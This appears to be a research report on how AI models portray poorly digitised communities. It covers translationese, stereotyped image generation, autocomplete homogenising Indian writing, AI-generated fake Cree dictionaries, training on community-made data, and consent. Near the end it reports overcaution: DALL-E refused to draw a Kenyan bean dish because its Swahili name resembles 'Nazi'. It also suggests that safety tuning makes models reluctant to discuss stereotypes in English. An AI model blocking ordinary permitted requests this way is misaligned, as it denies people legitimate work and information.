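Poor grammar and poor portrayal are separate problems, and a developer can fix one without fixing the other. Linguists call text that keeps the habits of the language it was translated from *translationese*. Lin, Thaler and colleagues (2025) studied it in Bavarian, which is closely related to standard German, in *Construction-Based Reduction of Translationese for Low-Resource Languages*. They distinguish translationese, which can be correct word by word and still sound like German, from outright mistranslation, as when their model translated the German word for "cake" with the Bavarian word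 for "kitchen".

Bavarian speakers can double the article, saying roughly "a quite a jolly boy", a construction that standard German lacks. The researchers took sentences from the Bavarian Wikipedia, translated them into German with GPT-4, and used simple rules to insert the doubled article into many of the Bavarian sentences. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the original pairs and another on the edited pairs.

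Two native speakers preferred the second model's translation in 103 of 141 test sentences (73 per cent). Both had co-written the paper, and they thought the construction was out of place in 28 of the 70 sentences where the model used it, such as one about a hash sign in computing. The training clearly made the output more Bavarian in form, but it didn't change the content. A translated story could double its articles correctly and still repeat the stereotype that all Bavarians wear lederhosen.

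Faithful translation can preserve a stereotype. *AFRICAPTION* (2025) machine-translated English image captions into African languages, then checked each one automatically by translating it back into English and measuring its similarity to the original. If an English caption calls a woman in a market "tribal", a Yoruba version that does the same will score better than one that calls her a shopkeeper. Native speakers also rated some captions to ensure that they fitted their context, but the Ewe captions received only two ratings, and a few ratings can't remove stereotypes from a whole collection.

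Wikipedia is probably a more important source of translated descriptions of communities than advertising sites are. An English article about a Nigerian district was probably written mostly from outside Africa. If a volunteer machine-translates it into Hausa and corrects every grammatical mistake, it is still an outsider's account, but a model's developer can't tell that from the text. Filters that look for clumsy sentences won't catch it, and fewer readers will notice as translation improves.

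No one knows how often this shapes a model's output. Global Voices argues that the answers of widely used AI tools reflect the worldview of English speakers in rich countries, but it has no data of its own. Prompting a model in a local language doesn't guarantee a better portrayal. Indian annotators found more cultural mistakes in models' stories in Indian languages than in English ones, and several models gave Africans the "backward" role more often in Nigerian Pidgin than in English. Both results could come from a shortage of text in these languages rather than from translated text, and neither study tested this by training models on different corpora.

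### Can translated text still help?

For many languages, the realistic alternative to translated text is almost no text. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) tested a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, as a translator across 31 African languages. Before further training, it averaged 2.27 on BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. After training on African-language data, it produced usable translations for languages such as Fula, Wolof and Kikongo, which it could barely translate before. The trained model came close to Google Translate for Swahili (72 against 76) but was far behind for Kinyarwanda (25 against 70).

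Translation systems learn from pairs of sentences, one of which is usually a translation of the other, so some translated text is unavoidable. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from translated rather than original writing.

A large corpus with some bad sentences may produce better translations than a small clean one. In Kreutzer and colleagues' comparison, translation quality correlated more strongly with the size of a language's corpus (0.66) than with its share of correct sentences (0.44). The correlation was strongest (0.73) for the product of the two, which estimates the number of correct sentences. The comparison covered only 21 languages, so the differences between these correlations are uncertain. Kreutzer and colleagues think machine-made text may still be useful, though it can also teach a model unnatural patterns.

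It also matters which side of a translation pair the machine wrote. In the Bavarian experiment, the sentences the model learned to produce came from the Bavarian Wikipedia, apart from the inserted articles, and GPT-4 wrote the German input. Clumsy German input does less harm than clumsy Bavarian output, because the model isn't learning to write German. This arrangement would also help with content, since the subjects would come from whatever Bavarians had written about. But it requires some original text, which the smallest languages lack.

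Filtering can leave too little text to be useful. Thompson and colleagues suggest detecting and removing machine translation, and sentences that exist in many languages would be a good place to start. Kreutzer and colleagues instead filtered out sentences in the wrong language. This raised the share of correct sentences in a Lingala corpus from 8 to 80 per cent, but it also removed half of the correct Lingala and left about 3,000 sentences, which they thought was probably too few to build anything useful.

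## What harm do these portrayals do?

A stereotyped picture or a fake dictionary can harm the people it depicts, community members who use AI tools, and outsiders who come to believe it. The evidence for these harms is uneven. Researchers have mostly asked depicted people for their opinions. They have studied how users write in a careful experiment. They have tested outsiders' beliefs only over short periods, and mostly with stereotypes about gender or race.

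### How Indians judged pictures of India

For *Do Generative AI Models Output Harm While Representing Non-western Cultures* (2024), Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues held five focus groups in late 2023 with 25 people who had grown up in India or had lived abroad for no more than ten years. Participants suggested prompts, and the researchers ran the most common ones through Stable Diffusion 2.1 in front of them, generating four pictures at a time. The study extended *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), which had examined pictures of several South Asian countries.

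Participants were most offended when they corrected a prompt and the pictures still showed the stereotype. They didn't much mind that "Indian woman" produced village women, since about two thirds of Indians live in rural areas. But a prompt for a woman from South Bombay, one of the country's most expensive districts, produced someone who looked just as poor, and "Indian people in Western attire" still produced women in sarees. One participant called this kind of picture "so demeaning".

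They also objected to what the researchers call *cultural misappropriation*, when a picture puts details from one culture into the wrong setting. Dancers in the pose of Odissi, a classical dance from eastern India, wore their headpieces above the forehead instead of towards the back. Pictures of an "Indian breakfast" put dishes from different regions on one plate, apparently with fried eggs, which offended a vegetarian from Gujarat. The festivals shown were nearly all Hindu and northern. Poor families frowned and had darker skin than rich ones. The software blocked pictures of an "Indian goddess" as indecent but allowed a bare-chested "Indian god".

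Researchers call these *representational harms*, meaning that an unfair depiction counts as harmful in itself, whatever happens afterwards. The study is good evidence of harm in this sense, because few people are better placed than Indians to say whether a picture of Indians demeans them. But it can't show any lasting effect on the participants. It had no comparison group, the paper quotes complaints without counting how many people shared them, and the researchers recruited partly through their own social networks.

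Not everyone objects to such pictures. In Kiden and colleagues' workshops, a Lebanese participant thought the output reflected reality, while a British participant found it harmful and compared it to aid organisations' imagery.

*The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms* (2024) suggests that stereotyped output could also cause psychological harm through *stereotype threat*, in which people who expect others to judge them by a stereotype become watchful for signs of it. The paper cites an experiment in which women who read words such as "lipstick" and "soft" then expressed a stronger preference for the arts over maths. The experiment didn't use AI output, and larger studies of stereotype threat have often found weak effects or none. There is therefore little direct evidence that stereotyped AI output causes psychological harm.

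### Writing with an autocomplete that suggests Christmas

AI tools can also change how members describe their own culture. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had spent their whole lives in one country each wrote four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and the fourth asked the boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly gave 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans an autocomplete based on GPT-4o, which suggested up to ten words whenever they paused. Its first suggestion to Indians was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

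The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic was 0.48 when neither group had suggestions and 0.54 when both did. Some increase is unsurprising because the same assistant was helping everyone, so comparisons where only one group had help are more informative. Suggestions made Indians' texts more like those of unaided Americans by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans' texts more like those of unaided Indians by 0.12.

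If the scores follow bell curves, 0.22 means that a random pair of texts with an aided Indian writer is more similar than one with an unaided Indian writer about 56 times in 100, and 0.12 means about 53 times. The suggestions therefore seem to have moved Indians' writing towards Americans' more than the reverse, but both effects were small and the paper doesn't test the difference between them. The significance tests also treat thousands of pairs as independent, although each writer appears in dozens of them, so the results are less certain than the tests suggest.

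In another test, software classified each text as written by an Indian or an American. Its accuracy fell from 90.6 per cent without suggestions to 83.5 per cent with them. For the leave requests, which rarely mention dishes or festivals, accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent, close to the 55 per cent that always guessing "Indian" would have achieved. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the suggestions changed style as well as content, and they found that corrected grammar couldn't explain the change. But phrases such as "finds you well" were among the most common suggestions for these emails, so accuracy may have fallen just because both groups adopted the same stock phrases.

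The clearest examples of an outsider's view come from the texts about food and festivals. Without suggestions, one Indian described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi at Diwali, and another described Malabar-style biryani with date chutney. With suggestions, Diwali became a time of "happiness and warmth", and biryani had "rich flavors and spices". The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the change, so the examples don't show how common it was.

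The evidence that the suggestions changed what people chose to write about is weaker. Three Indians with suggestions named sushi as their favourite food, and none without suggestions did. If those three would have chosen sushi anyway, random assignment would have put all of them in the group with suggestions about 21 per cent of the time. The share who chose Christmas was nearly the same in both groups, at 12.5 per cent without suggestions and 13.9 per cent with them.

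With the suggestions, writing time fell by 35 per cent for Indians and 30 per cent for Americans, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper's claim that Americans gained more efficiency is true only per accepted suggestion, because Indians accepted more suggestions.

This is the strongest evidence of an effect on users because participants were randomly assigned. Whether the effect is harmful depends on the writer, since someone emailing an American boss may want to sound American. Most of the Indian participants had university degrees, and India has far more digital text than Papua New Guinea, so the effect could be quite different for people from poorly digitised communities.

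### An invented Cree teacher and an invented Aboriginal presenter

Some people use AI to pose as members of a community. In 2024 Amazon was selling a series of near-identical books on indigenous languages for 45 to 65 Canadian dollars each. One was *The Most Frequently Used Plains Cree Adjectives* by Thomas Bear, supposedly a distinguished expert. APTN News, Canada's indigenous broadcaster, found no trace of Bear outside Amazon (*Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book*). The title itself was suspect, because Cree barely has adjectives. Kevin Lewis, a Plains Cree teacher, looked at a sample and found that most of the words were mistranslated or invented.

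The linguist Antti Arppe checked a few Plains Cree entries from the series and reports in *AI – Artificial Idiocy, not Intelligence* (2024) that five of the first eight verbs and three of the first seven nouns were entirely wrong. One entry translated the word for "beaver" as "time". ChatGPT produced similar nonsense when Arppe asked it for common Cree verbs, so AI probably wrote the books, though APTN couldn't find out who was selling them.

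Laurie McLeod-Shabogesic, who coordinates language work for the Anishinabek Nation in Ontario, had bought the Ojibwe book in the series. She reported it to Amazon and warned other learners, according to Becking's *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern*. She said such books hurt learners, who later have to unlearn the mistakes, and that people are especially sensitive about these languages because of the trauma of Canada's residential schools. Amazon removed several titles after APTN contacted it, but the Ojibwe series reappeared under new listings. Dictionaries and elders' teachings generated by AI were still circulating in March 2026, according to CBC's *Be wary of AI-generated content on Indigenous cultures, say experts* (2026).

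Buyers paid for a textbook and got wrong words, much like the nonsense that filled the Greenlandic Wikipedia. This harm is unusually concrete, but its scale is unknown because there are no sales figures.

The other invented member was much more popular. In December 2025 Keagan Mason, a South African living in New Zealand, began posting videos of "Jarren", an AI-generated Aboriginal man who presents Australian wildlife, sometimes in body paint. The accounts, called Bush Legend, soon had almost 200,000 followers and offered subscriptions for $2.99 a month, according to *Social media accounts featuring AI-generated Indigenous host slammed as 'digital Blackface'* (Guenzler, 2026). Filters deleted comments that said the videos were AI-generated. Mason had previously used Māori avatars to present made-up news.

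Reports differ on how open Mason was about using AI. Guenzler writes that the Facebook and Instagram videos had no AI label. Tamika Worrell, an Aboriginal scholar, writes in Live Science's *Indigenous TikTok star 'Bush Legend' is actually AI-generated* that the profiles disclosed the use of AI and some videos had watermarks, but that many viewers wouldn't notice.

Terri Janke, an indigenous lawyer, objected that the avatar takes space from real First Nations voices. Peter Lucas-Jones, who runs the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media, said people expect indigenous people to make indigenous content, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Man behind digital blackface controversy revealed as living in NZ* (2026). Mason responded with a video in which Jarren said that he wasn't there to represent any culture and that the channel was about animals. Worrell asked why a channel about animals needed an Aboriginal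 man.

The deception and the size of the audience are well documented. Reconciliation SA's *Beyond appropriation* is one of the reports that argue Jarren took viewers or income from real presenters, but there is less evidence for this. These reports don't compare real presenters' audiences before and after Jarren appeared, and some of his followers might never have watched an Indigenous ranger anyway.

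### Do stereotyped pictures change viewers' beliefs?

Experiments suggest that stereotyped AI images can make people's answers more biased, at least for a few minutes. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) reports four studies in which people looked at six generated images, answered questions about each one and then answered a more general question. In one study, some participants saw only Middle Eastern men with beards, which is how Stable Diffusion XL tends to draw them, while others saw a more varied set. Compared with people who saw no images, those who saw the model's typical images gave more biased answers in three of the four studies, and those who saw the varied images gave less biased answers in all four.

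The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results. But participants answered straight after seeing the images, so the studies can't show whether the change lasted until the next day. Some participants may also have taken the six images as a hint about the answer the researchers expected.

Other experiments have used stereotypes about jobs and gender. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* showed some participants Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, 85 per cent of whom were white men, and others abstract patterns. Those who saw the managers became more likely to pick a white man as the financial manager from a group of faces. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, a simulated AI recommended character traits for men and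 women in photographs, and its recommendations could strengthen or reverse participants' gender stereotypes.

Flattering portrayals may lead people to judge real people more harshly. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), raters gave AI-generated faces an average of 5.75 out of 7 for attractiveness and real faces 2.99. People who had seen the AI-generated faces then rated the same real job candidates lower than people who hadn't. The study is about beauty rather than culture, but something similar may happen with Jarren. Worrell has read comments on Jarren's videos that praise him and denigrate all other indigenous people.

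There is reasonable evidence that generated images can briefly shift people's judgements, but hardly any on whether they change beliefs about poorly digitised communities, or on how they affect people who see them for years alongside news, films and charity campaigns.

### Do stereotypes raise African countries' borrowing costs?

The best-known estimate is that stereotypes cost African countries $4.2 billion a year in extra interest. Wilke, Ferreira and colleagues (2024) published it in *The Cost of Media Stereotypes to Africa*, a report by the consultancy Africa Practice for Africa No Filter. They collected English-language articles about elections held between 2017 and 2019 in four African countries and three elsewhere, from the year before and the year after each vote, and used software to classify each article's tone.

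One estimate of how much negative coverage adds to African countries' interest bills assumes that each country should have the same share of negative articles in seven global news outlets as a country with similar political risk. It also assumes that eliminating negative coverage entirely would cut interest rates by a tenth. Kenya's share was 40 percentage points higher than that of Malaysia, its comparison country. On these assumptions, Kenya's interest bill of $4,073 million should have been 4 per cent lower (40 per cent of a tenth), a saving of $163 million.

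| Country | Negative articles | Comparison | Annual interest | Estimated extra cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Egypt | 66% | Thailand, 32% | $14,550m | $495m |
| Kenya | 88% | Malaysia, 48% | $4,073m | $163m |
| Nigeria | 69% | Malaysia, 48% | $3,200m | $67m |
| South Africa | 38% | Denmark, 31% | $14,865m | $104m |

The assumption of a tenth is the weakest step. Wilke and colleagues based it on an earlier study's correlation of 10 per cent between media tone and the risk that a government will default, and on their own average correlation of −0.09 between tone and bond yields. A correlation measures how consistently two things move together, not how far one would fall if the other changed. A correlation of −0.09 also means tone accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in yields.

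A country's real problems can cause both negative coverage and high interest rates. Violence around Kenya's 2017 election killed dozens of people, so even fair reporters would probably have written more negative articles about Kenya than about Malaysia. The report acknowledges that national circumstances like these explain some of the difference in coverage, and it found no clear short-term link between coverage and foreign direct investment.

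The $4.2 billion is the top of a range that starts at $400 million. The top figure seems to come from applying Kenya's loss (0.144 per cent of GDP) to every African country, and the bottom figure from applying Nigeria's (0.014 per cent). The four countries combined lose about 0.056 per cent of their GDP, and the same rate across the continent would be roughly $1.6 billion. The report says "up to" $4.2 billion and calls the figure an indicator of magnitude, but Africa No Filter's press release omits both qualifications.

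The articles date from 2016 to 2020, before chatbots were in wide use, and the calculation includes nothing written by a model, so it doesn't measure AI's effect on borrowing costs. AI could raise those costs if lenders relied on summaries gloomier than the news, or lower them if the summaries were more favourable. To find out, researchers would first need to know how lenders use these tools and then compare the summaries with the news coverage they replace.

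## Does text written by members change what models produce?

If outsiders' descriptions cause models' stereotypes, a model trained on members' descriptions should produce fewer stereotypes. Collecting more material from members is the most commonly proposed remedy, but it only works if the stereotypes arise because outsiders wrote the text. A stereotyped portrayal of a Malawian family could have at least five causes, and training on members' descriptions would have a different effect for each.

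| Possible cause | The stereotype should weaken if researchers… |
| --- | --- |
| Too little material about the community | add more, from the same mix of authors |
| Outsider authorship | replace outsiders' texts with the same number of members' texts |
| A prompt that names a nationality | imply the place in some other way |
| Sampling | stop favouring the likeliest outputs |
| Tuning | test the same model before tuning |

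Most experiments with "local" data change the language or the amount of material. Authorship usually changes too, but only as a side effect, so the results are hard to interpret.

### Asking in a local language

Changing the language of a prompt is the easiest test, because the model stays the same and the prompt need not name a nationality. In the *SoS* study of image generators, the language alone brought out national clichés. Finnish prompts often produced snowy forests, and more than 68 per cent of Stable Diffusion's pictures for them contained trees. Another generator, FLUX, produced 61.9 per cent of the visual stereotypes that SeeGULL lists for China when given Chinese prompts. Its pictures from Finnish prompts included none of the stereotypes listed for Finland, partly because the list covers some countries thinly.

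Urman and colleagues got a different result for Switzerland. They compared pictures made from prompts in German, French or Italian, from the same prompts in English, and from automatically rewritten versions of the English prompts. Changing the language mostly changed generic details, such as billboards and stovetops, while the rewriting added fondue and lederhosen. The results may differ because German, French and Italian are also the languages of other countries, whereas Finnish is closely associated with Finland.

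The evidence for text is also mixed. *Which India Survives Translation?* found that prompts in regional Indian languages made stories less faithful to particular oral traditions than English prompts did. It also cites work by Wang and colleagues, in which prompts in several languages made answers more varied and roughly halved the number of invented facts. Both findings could be right, since a model can give more varied answers in a regional language and still have learned little about one district's tales.

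Sometimes the problem lies in the language itself, not in who wrote about the culture. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, tested models on 58,086 names of dishes, places, people and other things associated with Arab or Western culture. In one test, a model filled the gap in sentences such as "Today's lunch is Arab, I've cooked …". The researchers paired each of 50 Arab items with each of 50 Western ones. The bias score was the percentage of pairings in which the model gave the Western item a higher probability, so 1,000 of the 2,500 pairings would give a score of 40 per cent. Nearly all the scores were lower, meaning less biased, in English than in Arabic, although models had trouble with food and drink in both languages.

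In another test, models had to find the name in a passage. The table shows how often Llama 3.3 70B succeeded.

| Type of name | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Arab, in English | Western, in English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Places | 80.7% | 95.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| Women's names | 63.4% | 77.4% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Food | 84.1% | 84.7% | 95.8% | 98.2% |

Scarcity explains some of these failures, since models often did badly on names that occurred fewer than ten times in a large web corpus. But they also did badly on Arab names that occurred more than a million times, many of which are also ordinary words. The name of the dish makloube also means "flipped", whereas "lasagne" written in Arabic letters has no second meaning. Similarly, the Moroccan town of Ouazzane is spelled like the Persian word for "weight".

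This problem is made worse because software first splits text into chunks called *tokens*. A very common word gets its own token, so the dish and the adjective share one. Models with the largest Arabic vocabularies did worst on such names, and the problem was most obvious in ARBERT, which was trained only on Arabic. Adding more Arabic text would therefore not necessarily help, whoever wrote it. Naous and Xu leave stereotypes to future work, so their results help explain why a model picks lasagne for an Arab lunch, but not why it uses stereotypes such as "vibrant" to describe the cook.

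Tuning may also explain why the language of a prompt matters. Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural (In)Competence*, asked four models whether people in the United States, the Netherlands or China would recognise a given stereotype. For American stereotypes, all four did better when asked in Dutch than in English. If prompting in a local language helped by drawing on local knowledge, they should have done better in English. In a sample of wrong answers, most of the models' reasoning was generic in English and took the culture into account more often in Dutch.

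The researchers suspect that safety tuning, which developers do mostly in English, makes models less likely to discuss stereotypes in that language. In support of this, an untuned version of Llama scored 0.406 out of 1 on the American stereotypes in English, compared with 0.272 for the tuned version. But in Dutch and Chinese, the tuned versions scored higher. The test measures whether models recognise stereotypes, and a model that recognises them may still use them.

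### Do Indian models describe India better?

Several countries now have language models built for their own people. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six Indian models with six global ones. Some of the Indian models were global models that Indian developers had trained further, so the researchers could compare them before and after that training. The table shows the share of correct answers to 46 questions about Indian customs and 20 about American ones.

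| Original model | Indian version | Indian questions | American questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | Gajendra | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
| Llama 2 7B | Airavata | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
| Gemma 7B | Aryabhatta | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | Sarvam-M | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

The researchers asked each question 120 times, which makes small differences look statistically significant. But there were only 46 questions, so a change of two points amounts to about one question. Gajendra also got worse on American questions, which suggests that the extra training damaged the model in general. The safest conclusion is that there is no sign of a large gain in knowledge about India. On 29 questions about Indian etiquette, Sarvam-M scored 35 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for the original model. One of its errors was to treat passing the salt with the left hand as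 fine.

The researchers also repeated the autocomplete experiment about favourite foods and festivals with 115 Indians, some of whom got suggestions from GPT-4o, some from Sarvam-M, and some none. Sarvam-M usually suggested Diwali as the festival, while GPT-4o suggested Christmas. But 92 per cent of Sarvam-M's first suggestions for foods and public figures were not Indian, and included pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. It called festivals "vibrant" and wrote "naan bread", which sounds odd in India because naan already means bread. When one participant chose Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue, as if the holiday were the American one.

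Another group used Sarvam-M with an instruction that the user was Indian. The model's first suggestions were then all Indian dishes, but it still wrote about "spices that tell a story". A developer can therefore correct which dish a model names without correcting how it describes the dish, which may still read like a tourist brochure.

Agarwal and colleagues blame the training data. The developers of three Hindi models, Airavata, Gajendra and Nanda, had machine-translated English examples into Indian languages to teach their models to follow instructions. Their collections of original Hindi were small; one had 6,000 how-to articles. The global models they built on had already been trained on vastly more Western text. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it by training two copies of a model on different data.

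Building a model in another country doesn't seem to be enough either. Meta's Llama, an American model, was better at spotting Dutch stereotypes in Dutch than Mistral, a European model. Qwen and DeepSeek, the two Chinese models among the five that Wan and colleagues tested on interview scripts, also wrote about the United States mostly as insiders.

More knowledge may not help a model that fails to use the knowledge it already has. Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* that broader datasets alone can't guarantee cultural competence, since models often recognise a cultural difference but ignore it in their answers. The Indian story annotators had also found that models got customs wrong in stories but right in a quiz.

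### Further training on local text

Training on original local text has produced better results than training on translated instructions. In *BertaQA* (2024), further training on Basque text improved a model's answers to questions about Basque culture. The answers improved even when the questions were in English, so the model had learned facts about the place as well as better Basque.

The closest comparison so far concerns Norwegian. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with the same design and amount of computing. Two learned from Norwegian web pages and two from English pages machine-translated into Norwegian. Throughout training, the first pair did better at completing Norwegian idioms and answering quiz questions from the national broadcaster, in both of the country's written standards.

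Translated text had strengths too. The second pair did better on Norwegian adaptations of some English reasoning tests. In five other European languages, models trained on translated text beat those trained on native text by about 15 per cent on standard tests. Translation itself may not explain the higher scores, because many such tests are translated from English and the English pages had passed a stricter quality filter.

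This experiment comes close to testing the effect of authorship but doesn't isolate it, because few of the English pages would have been about Norway. It therefore compares Norwegians' writing about their country with very little writing about it, rather than with foreigners' accounts. It also tests models' knowledge rather than their portrayals. Each model was trained only once, so some of the gap could be due to chance. Norwegian also has far more digital text than most of the languages this report covers.

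For languages with less text, a mixture of machine-translated and native text may work best. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) reports that models trained only on machine-translated text did worse on tasks that depend on cultural nuance, such as recognising abusive language. But after further training on a limited amount of native text, they often outperformed models trained only on a larger amount of native text.

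Even a clear improvement after "local" training can have a cause other than the local text. Spliethöver and colleagues gave their models extra training on general Dutch questions and answers unrelated to stereotypes, and Qwen's score for spotting Dutch stereotypes rose from 0.208 to 0.310. The training data were hardly local, since GPT-4 had recreated them in Dutch from an English collection. Llama's score for *American* stereotypes also rose, from 0.272 to 0.401, after more training in English, although it had surely been trained on plenty of American text already. The researchers think the extra training may have weakened Llama's safety tuning, so that it responded to the statements more directly.

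### Pictures that residents chose

Only one of these experiments gave a model material chosen by local people and then measured stereotypes. In *SCoFT*, Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues (2024) recruited people who had lived for at least five years in China, South Korea, India, Mexico or Nigeria, with at least five people for each country. Each person supplied 20 to 30 pictures of traditional and modern subjects with handwritten captions, giving 150 to 200 pictures per country.

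A set this small creates a problem, because a generator may simply learn to copy the pictures. The researchers therefore added three corrections to the usual training:

1. They penalised the generator for tying one detailed caption to one picture, by also training it with plainer captions of the same picture.
2. They compared pictures by general features, such as the objects in them, and not by exact colours and positions.
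3. They had the original generator draw a scene with the same layout as each real picture, and trained the new version to move towards the real picture and away from the generated one.

The third correction uses the generator's own stereotypes as examples of what to avoid. Fifty-one people from the five countries then ranked sets of four pictures, with 1 as the best rank. Each set had one picture from the original Stable Diffusion and one from each of three versions with successively more corrections.

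| Generator | Average rank, least stereotypical | Average rank, least offensive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original Stable Diffusion | 2.98 | 3.07 |
| Residents' pictures, first correction | 2.66 | 2.59 |
| Residents' pictures, first two corrections | 2.34 | 2.30 |
| Residents' pictures, all three corrections | 1.91 | 1.78 |

Encouragingly, a few hundred pictures made a visible difference. But the rank for stereotypes improved by 0.32 when the researchers introduced the residents' pictures and by another 0.75 when they used the same pictures with better training methods. The methods seem to have mattered at least as much as the new pictures.

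The experiment also can't show that it mattered who took the pictures. Residents chose and captioned every picture, but they took only some of them. They found the others through Google, and foreign tourists may have taken some of those. The experiment had no comparison set chosen by outsiders, so any 200 carefully selected and captioned pictures of Nigeria might have worked as well.

### Two collections that differ only in their authors

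The ideal test would use two collections of text matched in size, language and topic, one written by members and one by outsiders. Researchers would train one copy of a model on each collection and a third copy on neither. If both collections reduced stereotypes equally, the original problem was a scarcity of text. If only the members' collection reduced them, authorship matters. If neither did, the cause probably lies in the prompts, the sampling or the tuning. None of the experiments above has this design, and there seems to be no published experiment that does.

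The experiment wouldn't have to be expensive. The Flickr collection described earlier contains roughly 1,400 geotagged pictures of Sierra Leone by locals and 5,900 by foreigners, many more than Liu and colleagues needed. Researchers could select 1,000 from each group, matched by subject and year, and train a separate copy of an image generator on each set. Sierra Leoneans from different parts of the country could then rate the results without knowing which copy produced them. If one program captioned every picture, any difference would come from the photographs, whereas keeping the photographers' own captions would mean it could come from either. The effect of captions would therefore need a separate test.

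Each model would also need to be trained several times, because two runs on the same data can turn out differently. *Double Trouble* (2026), for example, studies how a second training language affects a model's internal representation of English, and compares that effect with the variation between English-only runs.

The intended reader may also affect how a text portrays a culture. A Papua New Guinean who writes for tourists may explain and embellish as much as a visitor would, while a foreign nurse who writes for her colleagues in Port Moresby may not. Researchers could ask members and outsiders to write about the same market or school, half of each group for local readers and half for foreigners. Comparing the four resulting collections would show whether the writer's background matters more than the intended reader.

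### Collecting dishes

Material made by members can also be used to test models, where its value is easier to show. In April and May 2024, Magomere, Ishida and colleagues asked people to describe dishes from their own cultures through a website for *The World Wide Recipe* (2024). Volunteer "community ambassadors" shared the link through their social networks, and a leaderboard encouraged people to submit more. The site worked on slow 2G connections, and 62 per cent of contributors used a phone. The resulting dataset, World Wide Dishes, has 765 dishes from 106 countries, with names in 131 languages.

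The researchers compared names and found that 462 of the dishes had no match in WorldCuisines, a collection about three times as large that comes from Wikipedia and related sites. That count may be somewhat high, because differences in spelling or accent marks can hide a match. WorldCuisines has ten entries for stuffed pasta in Italy but only one for "pottage", illustrated with a photograph of potato pottage with truffle. In Nigeria, pottage is a category like soup, and contributors to the smaller collection had entered three separate dishes, adalu, úkwà and akìdì.

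The researchers then asked three image generators for dishes from six countries, and people from each country reviewed the pictures.

| Country | Correct dish, DALL-E 3 | Correct dish, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | "Disturbing", average of three generators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 83% | 42% | 3.1% |
| South Africa | 54% | 16% | 4.6% |
| Kenya | 39% | 16% | 8.1% |
| Algeria | 29% | 10% | 6.8% |
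| Nigeria | 16% | 4% | 31.5% |
| Cameroon | 15% | 3% | 10.5% |

Reviewers used their own judgement of what was disturbing, so Nigeria's high figure may partly reflect who the reviewers were. Many African dishes appeared in rough clay bowls with generic "African" patterns, whereas contributors' own photographs showed ordinary plates and pots. An automatic check missed this contrast because it labelled most of the dishware on every continent as ceramic, a category that includes both clay bowls and dinner plates. DALL-E refused to draw *maharagwe ya nazi*, a Kenyan and Tanzanian dish of beans in coconut milk, presumably because *nazi*, the Swahili word for coconut, is spelled like the English word "Nazi".

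World Wide Dishes used its member-made data only for testing, so it doesn't show that such data improves a generator. It found that members can supply details that Wikipedia lacks and spot errors that software misses.

Contributors gave informed consent but received no pay. Magomere and colleagues plan to pay people if the project grows, and they acknowledge the risk of extraction, in which researchers take a community's knowledge and give the community little say over how it is used. The form was in English, and contributors submitted descriptions only in English and French.

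### Two language projects

Magomere and colleagues cite Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages, as one of the examples they followed. For a 2021 dataset called MasakhaNER, native speakers marked the names of people, places and organisations in news articles in ten languages. They were unpaid volunteers, but all of them became co-authors of the paper, which is likely to benefit a student more than a farmer. Some of the articles came from foreign broadcasters, including the BBC's Yoruba and Igbo services, so editors abroad had some influence over the text that members labelled.

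In 2018 the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media invited people to read Māori sentences aloud, and about 2,500 of them recorded more than 300 hours in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build speech recognition software. It controls them through a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which requires others to get permission and to use the data in ways that benefit Māori. It refused to sell such recordings to an American company. Recognising speech is a different task from portraying people, so neither project shows that models describe Yoruba or Māori people better as a result.

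### Communities that say no

Some communities choose to be poorly digitised and don't want others to put their material online. Several Pueblo communities in New Mexico, for example, restrict the writing of their languages, partly to keep religious knowledge among the people entitled to it.

The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, are meant to protect that choice. The alliance wrote them to complement FAIR, an older set of principles for making scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The two can conflict, because anyone can download an open dataset, and once a developer has trained a model on it, a community can't practically take its contribution back. Consent forms also cover only individuals, whereas authority to control belongs to a people. For example,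 a singer may consent to sharing a ceremonial song that her relatives think she has no right to share.

If a community withholds its own accounts, models will still learn about it from what missionaries, tourists and anthropologists have already published. A developer could respect the refusal by training the model to respond that it has little information about the community, instead of repeating stereotypes such as face paint.

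Communities that do take part face the opposite risk, that a few people come to speak for everyone. World Wide Dishes has about seven dishes per country. In the SCoFT experiment, each contributor supplied between a tenth and a fifth of a country's pictures, so one person's taste could noticeably change the generator's images of India. Volunteers also tend to have a phone, speak some English and know someone in the project. Paying contributors would allow poorer people to take part, but it could attract strangers using chatbots, as the market for Cree textbooks did. Recording each contributor's region, age and language would let a developer notice if all of a country's dishes came from its capital, though it wouldn't prevent any of these problems.
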